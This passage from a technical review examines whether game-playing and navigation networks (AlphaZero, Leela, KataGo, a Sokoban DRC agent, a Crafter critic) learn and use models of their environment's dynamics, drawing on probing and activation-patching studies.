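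Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is a well-known precedent for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025). Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action in every state. A more recent version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), proves that one can interpret a good regulator as having a model of its environment, but not that one must.

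### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it. In the terms of the first section, the dynamics are recoverable. A table listing the correct first action for every counting goal would meet the theorem's requirements for the first move. For the transition in the example, its entries would be "b" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "a" from k = 3 onwards. An observer could estimate p from these entries, but the table needn't store p anywhere, and changing one entry would leave the others as they were, as with the dashboard card.

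One argument is that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. This holds only for the activations across all goals taken together, since the activations for any single goal only have to determine one action.

Even a complete and accurate transition model may not be enough when the environment changes. Suppose a state records whether a heater is on and whether the room is warm. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination at the next step, but may not show whether the heater warms the room or a thermostat switches the heater in response to the temperature. An agent doesn't need to know this to pursue new goals in the same house, but it does need to know if someone replaces the heater. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new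 goals in the same one.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem applies to agents that are competent at goals about how often a transition occurs. Giving an agent such a goal is close to asking it for p directly, so it is less surprising that its choices reveal p. These goals are useful because the observer doesn't need to know how the agent works or was trained.

Engineers usually train goal-conditioned agents to reach particular states, but success at this alone may reveal very little about the dynamics. In the theorem's environments, an agent that moves at random eventually reaches any given state with probability 1. It therefore achieves every goal of the form "eventually reach g" as reliably as the best possible agent, without using any information about the dynamics. A deadline would make success depend on the transition probabilities, but the theorem's goals don't include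 deadlines beyond the next step.

A policy for one fixed task is even further from the theorem's conditions. A network that plays a single board game takes a position as input, not a goal, so an observer can't give it a goal that offers a choice between "at most three" and "more than three". Its policy provides only a move, or a set of move probabilities, for each position. The theorem doesn't imply that this policy determines the game's dynamics, however well the network plays.

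## Policies trained to imitate search

Networks that play board games at a high level usually learn by distillation from a search that uses the exact rules. The search therefore uses a great deal of information about the consequences of moves to produce the training data. How much of that information does a network need to imitate the search, and how much does it learn in practice?

### The training loop

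*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced a general form of this training called expert iteration. A slow tree search is the expert, and a fast network is the apprentice trained to imitate it. The improved network then guides the search towards promising moves and helps evaluate positions, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate.

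DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero combine this loop with self-play. AlphaZero started from random play with no knowledge of the game except its rules, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move it plays, the program repeats four steps hundreds of times:

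1. It follows moves already in the tree, favouring those with good results so far, those to which the network gives a high probability, and those it has rarely tried.
2. At the edge of the tree, it uses the rules to work out the position after the next move and adds that position to the tree.
3. The network evaluates the new position, giving a value v and a probability p(a) for each move a.
4. The program carries v back along the path, updating the average result of each move on it and adding 1 to that move's visit count.

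The search visits better moves more often. Suppose that after 100 repetitions, three legal moves have 70, 20 and 10 visits. Dividing these counts by 100 gives the target probabilities π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The program then chooses a move, usually one with many visits, and continues until the game ends. It labels every position from the game with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move won, 0 for a draw and −1 if that player lost.

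The network learns from these positions and their labels. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

The first term pushes the predicted value towards the result of the game, and the second pushes the move probabilities towards the visit counts. If the network gives the three moves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second term is 0.89. It reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the probabilities match π.

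The search generates next positions in step 2, but the targets don't contain them. The program reduces all the positions it examined after the first move to the number 0.7 before it calculates the loss. The position that follows the chosen move does enter the training data, but as a separate example with its own π and z, and the loss doesn't link the two examples. MuZero, by contrast, calculates its loss by running a learned model through several consecutive moves.

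The network may not even have to learn which moves are legal. In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

### What imitation requires and what it permits

A network trained to imitate search has to match the search's output on positions like those in training. A table of the search's answers for every training position would achieve the lowest possible loss on those positions without containing any rule for getting from one position to the next. But chess games soon reach positions that nobody has seen before, where the table would be useless, so the network has to generalize. It could use rules of thumb, such as valuing a knight that attacks the king and queen at once, or it could work out what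 would happen after each move. Either method, or any mixture of them, could achieve a low loss.

Even if a network represents the consequences of moves, it can't use that information to adapt to new rules without further training when its only input is the board. Suppose a tournament bans pawns from moving two squares on their first move. A search that has the new rule adjusts immediately, because it applies the rules at every step. The network's evaluation of a given board stays the same, because its input is the same under both rules. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's design worked for chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

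### Playing without the search

One way to measure what a network has learned is to run it without search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the full AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning. The network alone, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. This is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search, but far enough below the full system that the network would almost never beat it.

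Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distil a search more completely. They used Stockfish 16, a very strong engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human chess games, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

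The largest transformer had 270 million parameters and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between engines and tested each on 10,000 puzzles:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
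| AlphaZero, full | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorization can't explain the transformer's success, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Its input is the current board and a move, such as e2e4, and it isn't given the board that results. Its predictions must therefore account for what the move changes, at least as far as this affects the chance of winning.

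A policy trained to imitate search could play well without looking ahead itself, so strong play alone doesn't show which method it uses. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a network without search finds the only move that draws and correctly judges the position to be a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Looking a few moves ahead is a poor way to recognize a fortress, because the attacker can always try something else, so the network probably recognizes the pattern.

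The rows for AlphaZero and Leela show more about what the policies lack. A player that uses the value network applies the rules to each legal move and evaluates the resulting board. With this single step of exact dynamics, AlphaZero gains 215 points over its policy alone and solves 82% of the puzzles instead of 56%. If the policy already reflected the value network's evaluation of every next board, this step would gain nothing. The comparison is imperfect because policies and values learn from different targets, but it suggests that the policy misses some immediate consequences of moves.

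### Would ties hide the next board?

Ruoss and colleagues didn't test whether an observer could recover the next board from the win percentages they used for training, so the answer here is an inference from how they prepared their data.

Chess gives no reward before the end of the game and has no discounting, so a move that gives White a 62% chance of winning must lead to a board that gives Black a 38% chance. An observer who knows every board's value could therefore look for one with that value, as in the lookup for deterministic environments.

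However, a great many boards would match. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins, and their data contained about 530 million boards, an average of about 4 million per bin. Stockfish scores boards in hundredths of a pawn, and near equality each bin covers about eight of these steps. The top bin covers every advantage of about 13 pawns or more and every forced checkmate, which Ruoss and colleagues counted as 100% however many moves it takes.

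Knowing which boards are one legal move away would help, but that is already most of what the observer wants to find out. Even with that knowledge, ties would be common. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If each move's value were equally likely to fall in any of the 128 bins, the chance that at least two would share a bin is about 97%. Real values tend to cluster, which makes ties more likely.

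Two details of the training could weaken this conclusion slightly. The targets are smoothed across neighbouring bins, which may preserve more of the original percentage than a bin number does, but this doesn't remove the ties in Stockfish's own scores. The network also outputs a probability for each of the 128 bins, so two boards with the same average value could have different spreads. An observer might try to use the spread to identify which board a move leads to, but nothing in the training makes the spread for a move match the spread for the resulting board.

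Ties would therefore almost certainly prevent an observer from recovering next boards from these values alone. This does not settle what the network represents, which we can learn only by examining its internals, as with the sealed device in the first section.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It was trained on games that an earlier Leela network had played with search, but they ran it without search. Its activations include a separate list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores about a particular square.

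They looked for signs of look-ahead in puzzles where it should matter most. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook's move is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. If the network works out this sequence before choosing the first move, it should have information about the third move on h4.

Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as moving one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that barely affected the output of a much weaker network. They then ran the original network on the original board and replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If the winning move's probability fell, the replaced activations had carried information the network needed.

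In the tenth layer, patching the destination square of the third move had an effect equivalent to reducing a probability of 50% to 13%. In the same layer, the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares with no special role was, on average, less than a third as large in log odds.

The second test removed connections between squares. One component in the twelfth layer often passes information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

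Other components carry information between squares along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant piece's components from carrying information out of the third move's destination square, the probability the network gave the winning move fell sharply in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the components for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these components to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

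For the third test, they trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations. It was 92% accurate. The same probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the information must have come from Leela's training rather than the probe's.

These results show that a network trained to imitate search can work out the consequences of moves, and that Leela does so in at least some positions. Leela represents this information in the sense used here, because changing it changes the output. But the tests found only a future move on the best line of play, which is much less than a transition model that could give the next board after any move. Leela also didn't have to learn how pieces move entirely from the search's choices, because its input includes, for each square, a list of the other squares that some piece could reach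 from it in one move. It still had to learn to apply this information to pieces in future positions.

The choice of puzzles also limits how far the findings extend. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those where Leela found the solution, the weak network missed the winning moves, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first piece moved to, usually to capture it. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play.

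### How far the look-ahead extends

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer sequences and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. A probe identified the seventh move's destination more accurately than the same probe on a random network, but its accuracy was low. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of this network's look-ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that its look-ahead covers more than one line.

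The effects depended heavily on which squares the moves went to. The connection-carrying component that stood out in the twelfth layer was most important when the opponent captured on the first move's destination and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single component had little effect. A general transition model would apply equally to all these patterns, so Leela's look-ahead seems to be a collection of more specialized mechanisms. Some of the difference may also come from the tests, which can miss information spread over many components.

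In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler ones made of often interpretable features, such as "a square that the opponent's rook defends", and traced which features influenced each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only about 7%, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel.

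In one example from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game. The checkmating move's probability fell to 9.3%, as it should, when they altered the network's activations so that a black rook appeared to defend h7. But it rose to 91.7% when they removed a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate. A one-move search with the exact rules would find the checkmate with or without that pawn.

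Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such misses are common in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move was the most probable at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such puzzles and repeated the tests for look-ahead on them. The effects were similar to those in solved puzzles but somewhat smaller, and a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

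The later layers seem to replace the winning move with safer ones. In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involves sacrificing material. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. On a general set of puzzles, the same adjustment fixed 519 mistakes and caused 129 new ones.

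Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the missed puzzles to check whether the network had been imitating a search that also preferred the safer moves. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. The training loss would therefore have penalized the network's answers if these positions had occurred in training, but they probably never did. Training required the network to play good moves in ordinary games, where caution usually works, but did not prevent it from being just as cautious in positions where caution loses the point.

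In 97% of the missed puzzles, the network's own value output gave a higher chance of winning to the board after the correct move than to the board after the policy's move. A program that used the exact rules to generate both boards and compared their values would nearly always have corrected the mistake. The network could usually rank the two boards correctly, but its policy didn't reliably make that comparison in these positions.

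### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Chess networks receive the complete board before every move, so they don't have to keep track of the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that learned to give directions in Manhattan without being given its current intersection. The researchers represented Manhattan as a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and used a route-finding program to find the shortest paths between pairs of intersections. The transformer learned to reproduce these directions from the start, the destination and the turns so far, without access to the map.

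For new pairs of intersections, 97% of the transformer's routes were the shortest possible, and nearly all its turns were legal. But legal turns are weak evidence of a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Because columns are rarely full, a program that keeps no record of the board and always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

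They therefore tested whether the transformer recognizes when two routes have reached the same intersection. If the routes also have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. The transformer scored only 0.10, where a perfect map would score 1. The problem also appeared when the transformer was forced to take detours. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

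Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on random walks through the city instead of shortest paths. It performed much better, completing 74% of routes validly even when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, and they concluded that its internal map was also incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk transformer and reached a different conclusion. They found a distinct pattern of activations for nearly every intersection. To test whether the transformer uses these patterns, they replaced one intersection's pattern with that of another intersection close to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the transformer then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection, compared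 with 8% when they inserted a random intersection's pattern.

They also tested whether the transformer encodes the streets, which are the transition model in this environment. For each direction, they trained a probe to predict the next intersection from the transformer's current activations. The probes were right for 89% of legal moves from intersections that weren't in their training data. This is much closer to a transition model than anything the chess studies found, since the probes can predict the results of moves in general, not only those on the best route.

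Beckmann and colleagues traced the transformer's errors to how it represents its current intersection. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and late in a long ride, when the destination is far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and others interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success in a severe detour test from 63% to 72%, which confirms that position errors cause some of the failures, though most failures persisted.

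This supports the claim of an internal map only for the transformer trained on random walks. When the same probes were applied to the transformer trained on shortest paths, they predicted the next intersection correctly just 23.5% of the time, and that transformer completed no routes in the detour test. A third transformer, trained on slightly varied shortest paths, did no better, although it was as large as the random-walk one. Both shortest-path transformers had learned roughly which direction the destination was in.

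The likely reason is that a random walk can turn up anywhere and go in any legal direction, so predicting it well requires knowledge of the whole street network. Shortest paths use a small selection of turns, and a transformer can imitate them well while knowing little about the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random-walk data contained 91 million routes while the other two sets contained 31 million and 2.9 million. Still, it suggests that imitating a planner's best choices can be a poor way to learn the map the planner used.

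Training a model to predict the next move may also give it a cruder representation of the environment. Beckmann and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up to the taxi study found that sequence models tend to group states that allow the same next moves. They also found this grouping in the random-walk transformer, alongside its accurate map. They argue that the grouping can be useful, because a transformer that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

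### A weakness in Go

Go programs have a weakness that human players have exploited and that neither a strong network nor a long search prevents. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest programs trained by self-play. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo fails to respond in time. The researchers found the attack using another network, and one of them learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several programs.

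Capturing a ring follows the same rule as capturing any other group, so if a network had learned a general way to check whether a group can escape, that method should also work on rings. KataGo's misjudgement suggests that it relies at least partly on patterns that work for the shapes common in its training games.

KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to the training data, so the network had to learn the correct responses as part of imitating search. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made the attacks harder but didn't stop them. A new version of the attack, with a larger ring, beat an updated KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move. The extra training seems to have taught the network about particular kinds of ring more than about rings in general.

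KataGo's search has an exact transition model, so it can compute the position after any sequence of moves. The original attack nevertheless succeeded even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. The search takes its evaluations from the network and spends most of its visits on moves that the network favours, so it can overlook a danger that the network misjudges. The weakness is therefore evidence about how the network evaluates unusual positions, and the network may still work out consequences in ordinary ones. The attack also shows that search with a perfect model of the dynamics can fail to correct a bad value function.

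## What has been found inside agents trained only on reward

The networks for chess, Go and taxi routes learned from examples that a computer generated using exact rules or a complete map. An agent trained only on reward gets no such examples, so any knowledge it has of the dynamics must come from its own experience or the design of its network. The most detailed evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A newer study examines an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

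### Probes and interventions

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns its input into an output. A linear probe is a formula for predicting a particular fact from these activations. For each possible answer, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its prediction is the answer with the highest total. Researchers record the activations in many situations where they know the right answer, then adjust the probe's weights until it is usually correct, without changing the network.

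A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose the network's later layers use only half of the activations. A probe could decode every object's position from the other half, yet erasing that half would not change the output. The activations may also contain the information only because the network copied part of its input into them.

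To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match. Almost any large disturbance will alter the output somehow, so the change has to be the predicted one, and researchers compare it with the effect of random changes of the same size.

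### When a representation counts as a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* combines these tests into criteria for saying that a network has a world model. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that sees a living room through a camera. The world model would be a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and it would have to meet four conditions:

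| Condition | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A simple function, such as a linear probe, can get the description from the activations | A probe so complex that it works out the answer itself |
| Learned | No equally simple function can get it from the raw input | A description that was already in the data |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can get it from the output | A description that the task required the network to produce |
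| Causal | Changing the description in the activations changes the output accordingly | A description that the network ignores |

A world model can meet the causal condition while controlling only part of the output. In 2017, researchers found a single activation that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing the activation at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative, but the activation didn't determine which character came next. A world model can also be local, working only for some inputs.

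These criteria concern the current state of the world, and the effects of actions are explicitly left to future work. A network could meet all of them by encoding an accurate floor plan and still contain nothing about where the robot would be after turning left. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, so a map of the current board would fail the "learned" condition anyway. The same four conditions can help determine whether the activations also contain what comes next.

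### An agent that repeats its computation

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, one square at a time. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. Because the layout changes from level to level, an agent can't memorize a route.

The best-studied agent is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers is a grid aligned with the board, with 32 activations for every square. A channel is one of those 32 activations taken across the whole board. A layer updates each square by combining the activations on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next. It outputs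 a policy and a value, and no part of it is designed to predict the next board.

The DRC solves more levels if it has more time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) made it stand still for six steps at the start of each level, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. The agent often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps first eliminated about 75% of these circles, so it seems to walk in circles to gain time for computation. But this behaviour doesn't show what the extra computation does.

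### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations for that square, so it had 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

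These probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network must have computed much of the information about future moves. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input helped very little, so the network stores what will happen on a square mostly in the activations for that square.

The correct predictions depend on the agent's future choices as well as the rules, so the probes recover a plan, not a transition model. But the plan has to follow the rules. If the agent is going to push a box one square to the right, the box's next push must start from that square. When Bush and colleagues drew each probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with mistakes.

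The researchers then changed the plan by adding the probe's weights to the agent's activations. They used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade ones, in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one and normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30% of cases, though this varied widely between sets of random weights. In 200 other levels, the researchers tried to make the agent push a box the long way round. They succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases for the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random changes.

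In selected examples, the network also revised its plans. It first planned to push a box through a corridor, which would have trapped the box or blocked the agent, then switched to a longer route. When the experimenters added a wall in the middle of a level, the network planned a route around it. It even connected boxes to targets after they removed the agent from the board. The network can therefore apply what it has learned to new arrangements of walls and targets. But the rules for moving and pushing stayed the same throughout, so these cases don't show what would happen if the dynamics changed.

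Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. During the wait, the probes predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy. The team also tested versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, and those with more readable plans gained more from waiting. This fits the idea that the agent uses the time to improve its plan, but many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

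### A plan that is readable but has little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study used similar probes on a standard set of hard levels. The probe for the agent's steps had an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The probe for box pushes scored 86.4. But when the researchers changed the activations, the agent followed the altered plan for boxes in 49.3% of cases and the altered plan for its own steps in only 7.1%.

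The agent's future steps are therefore easy to decode, but changing them in this way has almost no effect. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's walking in over 90% of cases, but their levels were easier and they edited a whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan at only one square, and suggest that the information on other squares contradicted the edit. A failed intervention may mean that the network doesn't use the information, or only that the researchers changed too little of it.

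### Channels that store future moves

In a later study of the DRC, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a trained network by eye rather than using probes. They found that 59 of the channels hold future moves. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can plan to push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down from the same square.

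To check these labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so their larger number doesn't explain the difference.

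They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. An edit counted as a success if it produced at least one of the alternative actions:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
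| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative because they come from channels that contain the action the network is about to output, so they fail the "emergent" condition. The result for box movement is more informative because those channels describe pushes that may be many steps away. The score for agent movement is lower partly because the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included times when it was.

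### Kernels that move a box by one square

The kernels between these channels provide the most direct evidence about dynamics. Suppose a box is in column 3 and the "box right" channel is active there. A kernel passes some of that activation to column 4 in the same channel, and on the next round to column 5. This matches the effect of a push, which moves the box from column 3 to column 4, where the agent can push it again. Other kernels pass activation backwards from the target. If the target is in column 8, the last push to the right has to start from column 7, and the one before it from column 6. A third group handles turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, such as from "box right" to "box down".

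Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation in the path channels, which stops paths from extending through those obstacles. The same kernels can carry the negative activation back along a path that has reached a dead end, which erases the path and lets another one grow. When two directions are both active on the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

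One experiment came close to editing the network's internal map. On a large board, the network's plan ran into a wall, and the negative activation there made the plan retreat and find the correct route. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a path through it. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels in which a plan had faded next to a square with negative activation. The edit stopped the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The network therefore uses its information about which moves are blocked when it forms a plan.

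Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path activations to action values because the strongest activation determines the choice. But the activations don't decrease with path length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually finds the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner. When the researchers gave it two partly finished paths, each two squares from completion, it chose the one with 13 steps over the one with 7.

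Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar channels and kernels. An automatic method labelled 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had the kernels that extend paths, and most had the mechanism that selects one direction over the others. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single training run, although all five networks had the same architecture.

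The network was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after two changes it also solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. Its final layers accept only the original board size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads off the next action. The plan still faded after 10 to 15 squares, so they strengthened the kernels that update the path channels, which extended it farther. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for this strengthening, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop.

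### Which part of the dynamics, and who supplied it

These results support a limited version of the claim that the DRC represents its environment's dynamics. Its weights encode how a push changes a box's position, its activations mark impossible moves, and both affect what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these as components of a transition model. A complete transition model would also give the position of everything else after a move, and nobody has found a part of the network that does this.

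To push a box to the right, the agent has to stand on the box's left. The revised plans in Bush and colleagues' examples suggest that the network takes this into account, but the kernels that shift a box by one square don't explain how it does so. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the agent's plan unnecessarily.

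The network doesn't need to predict the whole next board, because it receives an image of the real one after each move. When the agent or a box arrives on a new square, the network's response to the new image cancels the part of the plan just completed.

The architecture also makes this part of the dynamics easy to learn. A kernel covers a square and its eight neighbours, and every move in Sokoban ends on one of those neighbours. To encode the four directions, training only has to select one of nine positions for each, which allows 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. Since the network applies the same kernel everywhere, a rule learned in one corner applies to the whole board, even one of 40 by 40. A network without shared kernels would have to learn the effect of each move separately for each square, which means up to 256 links for 64 squares and four directions.

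The architecture provided a grid on which information moves between neighbours, and learning from reward turned it into a partial model of how boxes move. An untrained DRC has kernels of the same size, but its channels don't represent directions and its kernels don't extend paths or stop them at walls. The mechanism for choosing between directions was in place after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training.

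It is unclear how often this happens in other agents. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and preliminary evidence in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. But the ResNet, like the DRC, applies the same kernels at every position on the board, and Mini PacMan is also a grid game. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

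### Editing the world of a Crafter agent

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) study an agent with a different design. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common model-free method that trains a policy together with a value function (the critic). They make the broader claim that the critic has formed an implicit world model of Crafter.

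In Crafter, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures on a new map in every episode. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. The agent needs a stone pickaxe to collect iron, for instance, and an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The critic takes the agent's surroundings, inventory and health as input, but has no memory of earlier steps.

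Naderi and colleagues froze the critic after 10 billion training steps and edited the states it received. They took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond with an iron pickaxe, and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the critic encodes that collecting a diamond requires both, it should give the highest value to the version that has both. It did so in 95.61% of cases. It passed the same test with iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.67% of 6,567 cases. A third test replaced a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, with an unripe one. The critic gave the ripe plant a higher value in 99.31% of 1,883 cases. Random values would have passed the first two tests 25% of the time and the third 50% of the time.

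Two further tests involved health. The critic should value visible water most when the agent is thirsty and close to death. Naderi and colleagues compared how much removing the water changed the critic's value at high and low levels of health and thirst, and found the expected pattern in 82.25% of cases. For cows, which the agent can eat, they found it in 83.24%.

Naderi and colleagues also found that the critic relies heavily on the inventory. Its values start high and fall towards zero as an episode goes on, because fewer achievements remain. The critic has no memory of which ones the agent has completed, so it seems to infer this from the inventory. The researchers took one state from early in each of 10,000 episodes and one from late in the same episode, and swapped their inventories. In 89.06% of the pairs, both states had a lower value with the later inventory than with the earlier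 one.

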